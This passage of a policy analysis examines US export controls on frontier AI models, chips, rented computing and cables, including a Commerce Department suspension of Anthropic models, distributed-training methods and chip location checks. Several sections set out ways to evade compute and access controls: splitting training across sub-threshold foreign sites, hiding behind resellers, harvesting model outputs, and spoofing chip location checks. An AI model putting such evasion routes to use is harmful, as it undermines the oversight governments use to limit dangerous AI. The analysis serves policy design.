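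A better reply is that the model's output may itself be a controlled export. Suppose a user in Brazil asks Mythos for working code to break into a power company, and the model supplies it. The code has gone to Brazil even though the weights have stayed in the United States. Rozenshtein argues that some answers of this kind could count as technology under the EAR because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled cyber tools. The Commerce Department could add that it can't review each answer before the model sends it, so it has to restrict access when the safeguards are unreliable.

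That argument gives the department a plausible basis for acting against dangerous outputs, but it does not obviously justify what the department did. The letter named the models and did not mention outputs. Most of what Fable's users received, such as summaries and ordinary software, had nothing to do with controlled technology. To justify stopping all of it, the department would have to show that Fable's safeguards were failing, and it and Anthropic disagreed about whether they were.

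Anthropic might also have invoked § 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, but the argument would have been awkward for the company because it had made Fable widely available to use while keeping the software to itself. If using a model does not transfer it to the user, then letting millions of people use it does not publish it.

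The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many American sanctions, would be an even weaker basis for the letter than the EAR, according to Harvard Law Review. The act has supported restrictions on some cloud services for Russia, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to the whole world

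The letter's other legal basis, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can impose this requirement by sending an is-informed letter. Brian Egan writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters about exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but he calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

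A rule about military intelligence in named countries seems unlikely to allow the government to require a licence for a dentist in Norway. The government's best answer is that access could be diverted to military intelligence users. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a false name, buy one from a Norwegian reseller or route requests through a company in Singapore. If Anthropic could not tell the officer from the dentist, a requirement limited to China might have stopped only users who disclosed that they were there. BIS made a similar argument in November 2026 when it required licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

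Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But the diversion argument only partly explains the letter's scope. A foreign intelligence officer could still borrow an American's account, which the letter did not restrict. The argument is also stronger for Fable, which anyone could sign up for, than for Mythos, whose selected users Anthropic could identify. It is weakest for Anthropic's own staff, because the company knew who they were. The exemptions of 26 June covered trusted Mythos customers and Anthropic's employees, two of the groups that the argument fitted worst.

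Another defence is that the department had to act quickly. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, presents the case for stopping the exports first and settling the technical merits later. This is reasonable for a few days when the threat is grave, but urgency does not make access an export if the law does not treat it as one.

Even so, a court might have upheld the letter. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, and that some lawyers had been too quick to predict that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would fail in court. The government would probably have found the objection about exports harder to overcome than the one about scope. Judges often defer to officials on how serious a risk is, but have less reason to defer on what the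 word "release" means.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act in a more orderly way next time by putting models with specified capabilities into ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, and publishing the technical thresholds. Developers would know in advance which models worried the government, and the rule would apply to all of them. The listing would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export, because classifying an item does not change which acts count as exporting it.

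### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company is based in the United States but employs Canadian developers in Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion's Canadian staff would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign persons.

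MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform. Legion argued that the letter exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and that Fable and its outputs were protected informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion also signalled it would seek an injunction.

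The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed the suit. Legion then dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, and no court ruled on them. The Canadian developers would have made a useful test case because they used the model from outside the United States without receiving its weights. A judge might have had to decide whether the answers sent to them were exports and, if so, what was being exported.

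### Foreign employees of AI developers

The letter also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. The government's legal position was strongest for engineers who work directly with the weights. They have access to the technology itself, so allowing a foreign engineer to do this work is probably a release, even if a customer's use of the model is not.

Applying the rule to them could also have defeated its purpose. Rozenshtein warns that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it would also make recruiting abroad very difficult for American developers. BIS had anticipated this in January 2025, when it exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in favoured countries from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The June letter had no such exemption until Lutnick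 added one two weeks later.

The administration had considered a broader restriction before it wrote to Anthropic. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. About a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum took a more cooperative approach. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting personnel as one form of assistance.

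Vetting would distinguish between employees much better than nationality does. A company could investigate only the few people who handle weights or unreleased models. Vetting would take time and money, and some good candidates would fail or refuse, but a rule based on nationality would exclude all the good foreign candidates and miss an American who was willing to sell secrets.

Lifting the controls did not remove every export problem for foreign staff. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If it does, its answer may contain controlled technology, and Homeland Security Newswire warns that the test could release that technology to the tester. The developer might then need a licence for a foreign tester even though it needs none for the model.

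### Measures since July 2026

As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have issued another licence requirement for model access or a general rule on foreign employees of AI developers. The November rule deals with chips and servers, and BIS (2026) did not mention model access when it announced the rule. Whether the rule's provision on data-centre customers that supply models to D:5 companies applies depends on where and how a provider runs a model, not on how dangerous the model is.

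Congress could give BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act might cover a hosted model if the model itself counts as an item under the EAR. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process on the day it disabled Fable. A law that licensed the service directly would avoid the argument about exports, because the government would no longer have to show that a user who receives an answer has received the model.

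## How do cables, chips, rented computing, weights and model access differ?

To enforce a licence, a government has to be able to detect unlicensed activity and to stop licensed activity after revoking the licence. Both are fairly easy with an undersea cable, which comes ashore at a known place and stays there for decades. Model weights are very hard to control in either way because anyone with a copy can make another in minutes. Chips, rented computing and model access fall somewhere in between.

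The table assumes ordinary chips, without a built-in device that lets the seller switch them off from a distance.

| | Undersea cable | AI chips | Rented computing | Copied weights | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a government see it? | At landing stations and on public maps | In export records and large data centres, but poorly after resale | In the operator's customer records | Almost nowhere, since a copy is only a file | In the provider's account records |
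| Who controls its use? | The owner and the landing-station operator | Whoever has the hardware | The data-centre operator | Whoever has a copy | The provider |
| How long does it last? | About 25 years | Several years | As long as the contract | Indefinitely, though better models overtake it | As long as the account stays open |
| Can the user copy it? | No | No | No, but the user can copy the results | Yes | No, but the user can keep the answers |
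| How fast can someone stop its use? | Within hours, once the law allows it | Only by taking or disconnecting the hardware | Within minutes | Nobody can | Within minutes |
| Does stopping it undo past benefit? | No | No | Only if the user has no copy of the results | There is nothing to stop | No |
| How easily can the user replace it? | Easily on busy routes | With difficulty, if export controls apply | Fairly easily, if other operators have room | No need | Easily, if a rival model is as good |

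TeleGeography's *2026 Submarine Cable Map* shows 694 cable systems and 1,893 landing stations, so governments rarely have trouble finding a cable. Very large data centres are also hard to hide, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* calls tracking the multi-gigawatt ones straightforward. But governments can't tell from a cable map what anyone is sending, or from a satellite picture of a data centre who has rented the machines. Of those in the table, only the data-centre operator and the model provider can routinely connect a use to a paying customer.

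Cables also have substitutes on the routes that matter most for AI. TeleGeography's *Forecasting the Next 10 Years of Submarine Cable Investment and Kilometers* predicts an average of more than one new cable a year on the transatlantic, transpacific and intra-Asian routes between 2026 and 2035. Cables cost little compared with AI data centres. An Irish developer plans to build two transatlantic cables for about $500 million in total, according to *MDM Unveils $500M NARW 1 & NARW 2 Transatlantic Subsea Cable Systems* (Qiu, 2026). A government that controls the far end of an island's only cable has real power over that island, but few companies would put a large AI data centre there.

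### How much of a cable AI use takes up

Suppose a million people are using a chatbot at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token. The answers total 200 megabytes, or 1.6 gigabits, a second.

If the model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a link of 100 gigabits a second can send a copy abroad in 80 seconds.

Training one model in two countries needs far more network capacity. If the two sites exchange 2 terabytes of gradients (the changes each site has calculated for the model's weights) at every 10-second training step, they need 1.6 terabits a second. If they exchange the same amount once every 100 steps, they need 16 gigabits a second.

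For comparison, the transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 terabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Activity | Data rate | Share of MAREA's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for a million simultaneous users | 1.6 gigabits a second | 0.0008% |
| Copying 1 terabyte of weights in 80 seconds | 100 gigabits a second | 0.05% |
| Exchanging 2 terabytes of gradients at every 10-second step | 1.6 terabits a second | 0.8% |
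| Exchanging 2 terabytes once per 100 steps | 16 gigabits a second | 0.008% |

Planned cables have more capacity. S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon's Fastnet should carry more than 320 terabits a second from 2028, and that WorldLink, a $700 million cable between Europe and the Middle East, will carry 900 terabits a second. Real chatbot traffic would exceed the estimates here because networks add addresses and error checks to everything they send, but even ten times the estimated traffic would use less than 0.01% of MAREA's capacity.

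A government that wanted to use the cable licence to stop those million users would therefore have to identify one part in 125,000 of the traffic. Shutting down the whole cable would also block the other 99.999%, including traffic for banks, hospitals and people streaming films, and the chatbot's answers would probably take another route.

Cable rules are also too slow to stop weights from leaving. In the Pacific Light agreements, Google and Facebook promised to be able to restrict or stop traffic within 24 hours. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry 1,080 copies of the one-terabyte model in that time.

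### What encryption hides

Companies normally encrypt valuable data before sending it, so the cable operator cannot tell a model's answers from a company's accounts, or model weights from backup files of the same size.

Encryption does not hide how much data passes or when. If the operator also routes the traffic, it may see the network addresses at each end, although a customer can hide the addresses of the individual machines by sending everything through an encrypted tunnel between two offices. If a customer leases a whole wavelength or a pair of fibres, the cable operator may know only that light is passing through.

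The volume and timing of data traffic could still help reveal that sites are training a model together, because the sites stop transmitting while they calculate and then all transmit at once. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that someone might detect a divided training run from the amount of data each site exchanges and the addresses it communicates with. They add that this would be difficult unless cloud providers shared information, and that developers could probably disguise the pattern. In one internet-based run in 2024, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make that interval longer or less regular.

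Encryption on the cable does not hide a request from the model provider, which has to decrypt it to answer it. The data-centre operator knows which machines a customer has rented and how much power they draw, but it may not know what the machines are calculating.

### Training one model in several places

In each training step, a developer feeds the model a batch of data, calculates the gradient and adjusts every weight slightly. To split this work between sites, the developer usually gives each site a full copy of the model and part of the batch. The sites average their gradients in every step, so the copies stay identical. Engineers call this data parallelism.

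Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training large AI models across scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at typical home upload speeds.

Large companies solve the problem by building better connections. In 2025 Microsoft linked its new Atlanta data centre to one in Wisconsin, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'* puts about 700 miles away. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network reserved for AI traffic and more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

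Epoch AI also estimated the network needed for a much larger training run. In its scenario, 23 American data centres with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would have to exchange their gradients in less than a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown to 5% or less. That would require links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times MAREA's capacity. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

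This is the one case where a cable licence could seriously restrict AI training. Nobody could run that design across the Atlantic today. Even if the sites spread each exchange over the full five seconds, they would need well over 200 terabits a second, more than the total capacity of the MAREA cable. But a developer can avoid the problem by having the sites communicate less often.

### DiLoCo and its successors

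Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, where H might be 100.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model, which they all copy before the next round.

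If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θₘ is site m's version at the end, the M sites calculate Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). Subtracting Δ from θ would average the models, but the researchers got much better results by adding momentum, so that each update also includes part of the previous ones.

DiLoCo cuts total traffic by roughly a factor of H because the sites communicate only once every H steps. This accounts for the reduction from 1.6 terabits to 16 gigabits. In the original experiments, the method still worked with 500 steps between exchanges, though quality fell slightly.

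The original DiLoCo method did not reduce peak bandwidth, since every site still sent the entire model's changes at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) lowers the peak by dividing the model into fragments and sending their changes at different times while training continues. The steadier traffic would also leave less of a pattern for a cable operator to notice.

Both versions made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets each site train at its own speed. A central program called the syncer collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back updates. If a site fails, the others carry on. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system with eight such groups spent 88% of its time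 on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional one.

Other researchers compress the data that sites send. A site can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of compression with exchanges between neighbouring machines, so the machines never all have to communicate with one another at the same time. *Agora* (2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B over the internet with different layers on different machines, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model.

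But the copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than training one in step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Epoch AI estimates from published results that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same model.

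### The largest demonstrations

In April 2026 Google announced that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the run used 2 to 5 gigabits a second of bandwidth, which existing connections between data centres can often supply, and was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In Google's tests, models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The two methods also performed about equally in the detailed comparisons in Google's paper, which cover models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth instead of 198.

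A month earlier, the company Covenant AI had published Covenant-72B, a much larger model trained over much slower connections. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and that a blockchain system checked and rewarded contributions. At least 70 participants took part in total, but no more than 20 contributed to any one update. Each participant needed only 500 megabits a second to download and 110 to upload, about what a good home connection provides. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

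It is harder to say how much this reduced the model's quality, because nobody trained the same model in one data centre for comparison. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 had trained on almost twice as many tokens, which counts in favour of Covenant's method. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant had roughly matched a model that was almost three years old.

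Other attempts have done worse. Lidin and colleagues tested an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that volunteers approved by its developer were training over the internet. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Training had not finished, and the poor result may be due as much to the data and training choices as to the distance between machines.

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, based on the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, is roughly a thousand times higher. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because volunteers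 and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving. Under either forecast, frontier training will probably depend for several more years on large data centres that governments can find.

These methods could weaken limits on individual data centres much sooner. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 foreign data centres, staying below the American threshold at every site, and might be able to train a single model on all 14,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about six weeks, or around eleven after extending Epoch AI's figures for lost efficiency to 20 sites. A single site just below the threshold would need more than two years.

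This calculation describes a run about 40 times the size of the Covenant run, and nobody has shown that one that large would work. The sites might also count as linked under the American rule. But each operator would see a customer with 700 chips and an encrypted connection, and might not know about the other 19 data centres.

### Where a licence does most

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors work without a central coordinator. Microsoft's linked data centres are an example of distributed training, and a government can license Microsoft. Decentralised training is harder to license because there may be no single company to apply, and shutting down one participant achieves little. However, Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised run in 2025. The Covenant-72B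 training run, which had 20 participants, still relied on a validator to select contributions and on Cloudflare, an American company, to store them. A government that wanted to stop a similar run would do better to approach the storage company than the participants.

The best time to require a licence for a cable is before the owner lays it, when a refusal costs less and the route can still change, as it did when Google and Facebook gave up their Hong Kong connection. Revoking the licence later also works if the danger comes from the cable itself. For example, if the owner could use it to spy on traffic, the spying stops once the operator turns off the equipment. But revocation is a poor way to control what people do with AI, as the traffic figures show.

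Chips are easiest to control before they leave the exporter. If the government revokes the exporter's licence after some have shipped, it can stop the remaining shipments, but installed chips keep working. The government still has some influence over their owner, who will want spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. That influence may be strong over a commercial data centre but very weak over a military laboratory that already has what it needs.

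Some people have also proposed restricting the networking equipment that connects chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports growing doubts about this, because developers can now split large training runs across sites using a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them. Chips within each site still need fast connections, so restrictions on the equipment used there would lose less of their effect.

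With rented computing, a government can require a licence before the rental begins and can also have the operator disconnect the customer at any point afterwards. Revocation is quick and leaves the chips available for other customers. It works less well when the customer has divided its work among many operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s and draws them from 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Inspectors would then have to watch all the medium-sized sites as well as the few enormous ones.

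Export control of model weights depends mainly on the first transfer. A government can sensibly license a developer to send weights to a foreign data centre, or refuse if the weights look easy to steal from there. Revoking the licence after the transfer will probably achieve little. Because a thief won't apply for a licence, strong security at the developer may protect the weights better than an export rule does.

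Model access is the easiest to stop quickly, because every request goes to the provider. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours, but it had to do so for everyone because it could not tell its users apart. A provider that knows its customers can close a single account just as quickly, so the best time to identify customers is when they sign up.

### A training run stopped at 90%

Suppose a company plans to train a model for 100 days on 10,000 rented chips in one data centre, and the government revokes the operator's licence on day 90. The operator disconnects the company that afternoon.

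How much work the company loses depends on where it keeps its checkpoints, the copies of the unfinished model that developers save regularly in case of a breakdown. If its only checkpoints are in the data centre and the operator freezes them too, the company loses 90 days of work. This is the rare case in which revocation undoes a past benefit. If the company has copied a recent checkpoint elsewhere, it loses only the work done since that checkpoint. It can rent 1,000 chips from another provider and finish in another 100 days.

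A company that expects to lose its chips may not need to finish its planned training run. Developers often end training with a short phase on better data, during which they also make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. In the Covenant run, this phase used about 14 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the total. Lidin and colleagues found that it improved the model on harder tasks and slightly worsened it on some easier ones. The company could skip to this phase early and get a usable model, though a somewhat worse one than it had planned.

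Stopping the run would be harder still if the company had divided it among eight sites with Decoupled DiLoCo. Google designed the system to keep training when a site is lost to mechanical failure, and it would keep training in much the same way if a government closed a site. The other seven sites could finish the last ten days' work in eleven and a half days, and each would have a complete copy of the model. To stop the run, governments would have to close all eight sites or find and shut down the syncer, which would work only if the company could not start another.

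A revocation order for rented computing should therefore cover stored files as well as chips, and apply to every site the government can reach. It should also come early, because on day 10 the company has little worth copying and still needs the chips for another three months.

### Weights that someone has already copied

Suppose a foreign company lawfully received the one-terabyte model last year, and the developer's government now revokes the export licence. The developer must stop sending updates, but the company still has the weights. It can keep using them and can copy them for a partner in 80 seconds.

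The government can still try to limit the chips. Kryś and colleagues argue that copying a model's weights does not spread its full capabilities, because running it for many people takes specialised hardware that most organisations cannot afford. How much limiting chips would constrain a company depends on how many people it wants to serve. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could hold the model. At the efficiency assumed earlier for 758 H100s, these 16 could serve about 160 people at 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at the same speed would take roughly 100,000 chips.

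Export controls might therefore keep the company from offering a popular chatbot, but they would do very little to stop a team of 160 from using the model to look for weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. No government could rely on noticing 16 chips, and their owner may have bought them years ago.

The copy loses some of its value over time as better models appear and defenders fix the weaknesses it can be used to find. That helps against a company competing for customers, but not much if the model can already provide dangerous information that stays useful, such as how to make a weapon.

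### A model reached through a reseller

Now suppose the company has no copy of the weights and uses the model through a reseller in Singapore. The reseller has one account with the provider and 500 customers of its own. The provider's government decides that the company may no longer have access.

The provider can close the reseller's account in minutes, but that would also cut off 499 customers who have done nothing wrong. It could instead ask the reseller to remove the company. An honest reseller would do so the same day, but a dishonest one could claim to have done it and give the company a new name. The provider can read the requests, so it might notice similar questions arriving under the new name, but several employees of an ordinary business might also ask similar questions.

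The provider can close an account quickly, but it takes much longer to shut out the company behind it, which can look for another reseller. The provider could improve its chances of keeping the company out by requiring resellers to identify each customer and attach a separate code to that customer's requests. It could then block one customer without relying on the reseller.

A reseller may also run the model on its own machines, under a contract that gives it a copy of the weights. The provider then cannot cut off access by closing an account and has to rely on the contract. This is much closer to the case in which someone has already copied the weights.

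Even if the provider shuts off access promptly, the company keeps the answers it has already received and can use them to train its own model. If it sent 1,000 requests at a time and received 50 tokens a second for each, it would collect about 4.3 billion tokens a day. At that rate, it would take about three and a half days to collect 14.8 billion tokens, the amount Covenant AI used to turn its base model into a chatbot. The answers would not fully reproduce the original model, and a careful provider would probably notice so much traffic from one customer. The traffic would be harder to notice if the company split its requests among 20 resellers, each of which saw only 50 at a time.

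## What conditions could a licence carry, and can they be checked?

A government can attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it, but it must then check whether the holder keeps them. An accountant can spot some breaches in ordinary sales records. Others happen inside a data centre's computers, where officials see little beyond what the operator shows them.

### The January 2026 conditions on H200-class chips

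Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 15 January, it decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. To get this treatment, the exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and chip factories will not divert capacity from American orders;
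- the computing power of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves, at least by sampling;
- the chips are not for military or weapons uses, and nobody barred for those reasons or named on the Entity List will use them remotely;
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

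The exporter must also describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, BIS wants a list of remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume limit is simple to calculate. A seller that has shipped 400,000 chips of one model to American customers by the date of its application may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. BIS can compare the seller's figures with export filings. The laboratory's results should also be fairly reliable, because the laboratory is not allowed to have a stake in the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case treatment until they choose another.

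The promise about factory capacity is much harder to check, since it depends on what chips somebody might have made instead. The conditions on remote use are also hard to check. BIS may verify the exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require location checks or an outside audit of the buyer. If a company in Shenzhen let a military institute use its H200s under another customer's name, the exporter might never know.

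The easier treatment also applies only within China. BIS would consider a Chinese company's order for 1,000 H200s in Shanghai on its merits, but would apply a presumption of denial to the same order for the company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, where American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily.

There is little experience to judge these conditions by. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

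### What is public about the Gulf licences

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The licences are not public, and American law generally keeps such documents confidential. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the administration's statement that any licences for the region would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

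The government does not appear to have published the security standards, the required frequency of reports, the rules on who may rent the chips or the grounds for revocation, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company is meeting its conditions. Morgan Lewis finds that the administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks to individual deals, which gives some idea of the likely terms.

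An earlier American programme offers a fuller public model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a 2024 BIS rule required data-centre operators that qualified as validated end users to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Katten notes that BIS abolished the programme in November 2026 along with the Diffusion Rule.

### Who can see a breach

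A licence for a foreign data centre could carry any of these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose | Evidence of a breach | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and ownership | Keep barred companies out | A false name or hidden parent company | The operator, if the customer's documents are honest |
| Cap on computing | Prevent large training runs by certain customers | Machine allocations above the limit | The operator, or an auditor with its logs and bills |
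| Usage reports | Reveal sudden changes | Totals that do not match bills or power use | The operator, or an auditor who compares them |
| Location checks on chips | Find chips that have moved | A missing chip or a late reply to a signal | The chipmaker, or an inspector on site |
| Security standards for weights | Prevent theft | Unexplained copying or a failed security test | The operator and model developer, often too late |
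| Limits on subletting | Keep unidentified users out | A customer selling its access to others | The customer, and sometimes the operator |
| Outside audit | Test the operator's own reports | Conflicting records or a refusal | The auditor |
| Expiry and renewal | Force a new decision | Use after the licence has ended | The agency and the operator |

The operator has most of this evidence, and it may lose its licence if it reports a breach. Telecom mitigation agreements have the same weakness.

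### Checking customers

Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk chip sales. The exporter would collect the buyer's registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, and the intended use of the chips. The exporter would screen this information against government lists and use commercial databases to look for hidden links to barred companies. It would then file a standard form with BIS. BIS would compare the forms with shipping records to find discrepancies, such as a customer that had bought 2,000 chips but had no form.

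These checks work only before the sale, and the databases may miss a carefully built shell company. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks' effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could get round them. The rating is their own judgement, so a government cannot use it to work out what share of disguised buyers the checks would catch.

One proposal is to audit how much computing cloud providers supply to each customer. The provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation. If it cannot measure utilisation, it would have to assume a figure or estimate one from power use. Customers could also split their work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

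In January 2024 BIS proposed a general identity rule for cloud customers, but it does not appear to have adopted it. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, but the identity checks rested on a 2021 order.

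A licensing rule has to define the services it covers. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers customers who rent basic computing infrastructure. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) point out in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the same customers could train a model on a managed platform, where the provider sets up the machines and software for them. IAPS recommends covering these platforms too. Otherwise, a barred company could avoid the restriction by using one.

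### Checking where the chips are

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to measure how long a signal takes to reach it and return. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random message, and the chip answers with a code that only its built-in cryptographic key can produce. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away.

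If a server in Bangkok gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in the Chinese city of Kunming, about 1,270 kilometres away, because the signal would need at least 12.7 milliseconds to get there and back. Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the check can "rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be nearby on a congested network.

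A smuggler could exploit the allowance for slow networks. If officials accepted any reply within 20 milliseconds as coming from the Bangkok data centre, a chip in Kunming with its own direct fibre might pass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends more accurate location checks near the borders of restricted countries. More landmark servers would help, unless the smuggler took control of one and falsified its measurements.

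The published tests are encouraging but small. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which 169 measuring points responded. One reported an impossibly fast answer because its registered location was wrong, and the calculation discarded it. Neither result shows how often the method would fail across thousands of data centres, or against a smuggler with time to prepare.

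The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, and a machine in Thailand could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They tested 24 H200s in 480 runs of about three seconds each and correctly identified up to 100% of the chips. However, repeated measurements of the same chip occasionally varied a lot, and a large data centre has far more than 24 chips.

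Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the timing method would cost less than $1 million for chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on the same earlier study but puts setup and maintenance below $1 million over several years. A company like Nvidia could afford even the higher figure. Nvidia has already built optional software that estimates a chip's location about as accurately as other internet services do, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

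The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected diversion, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. A draft that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gave the Commerce Department 210 days to report on the methods it planned to propose.

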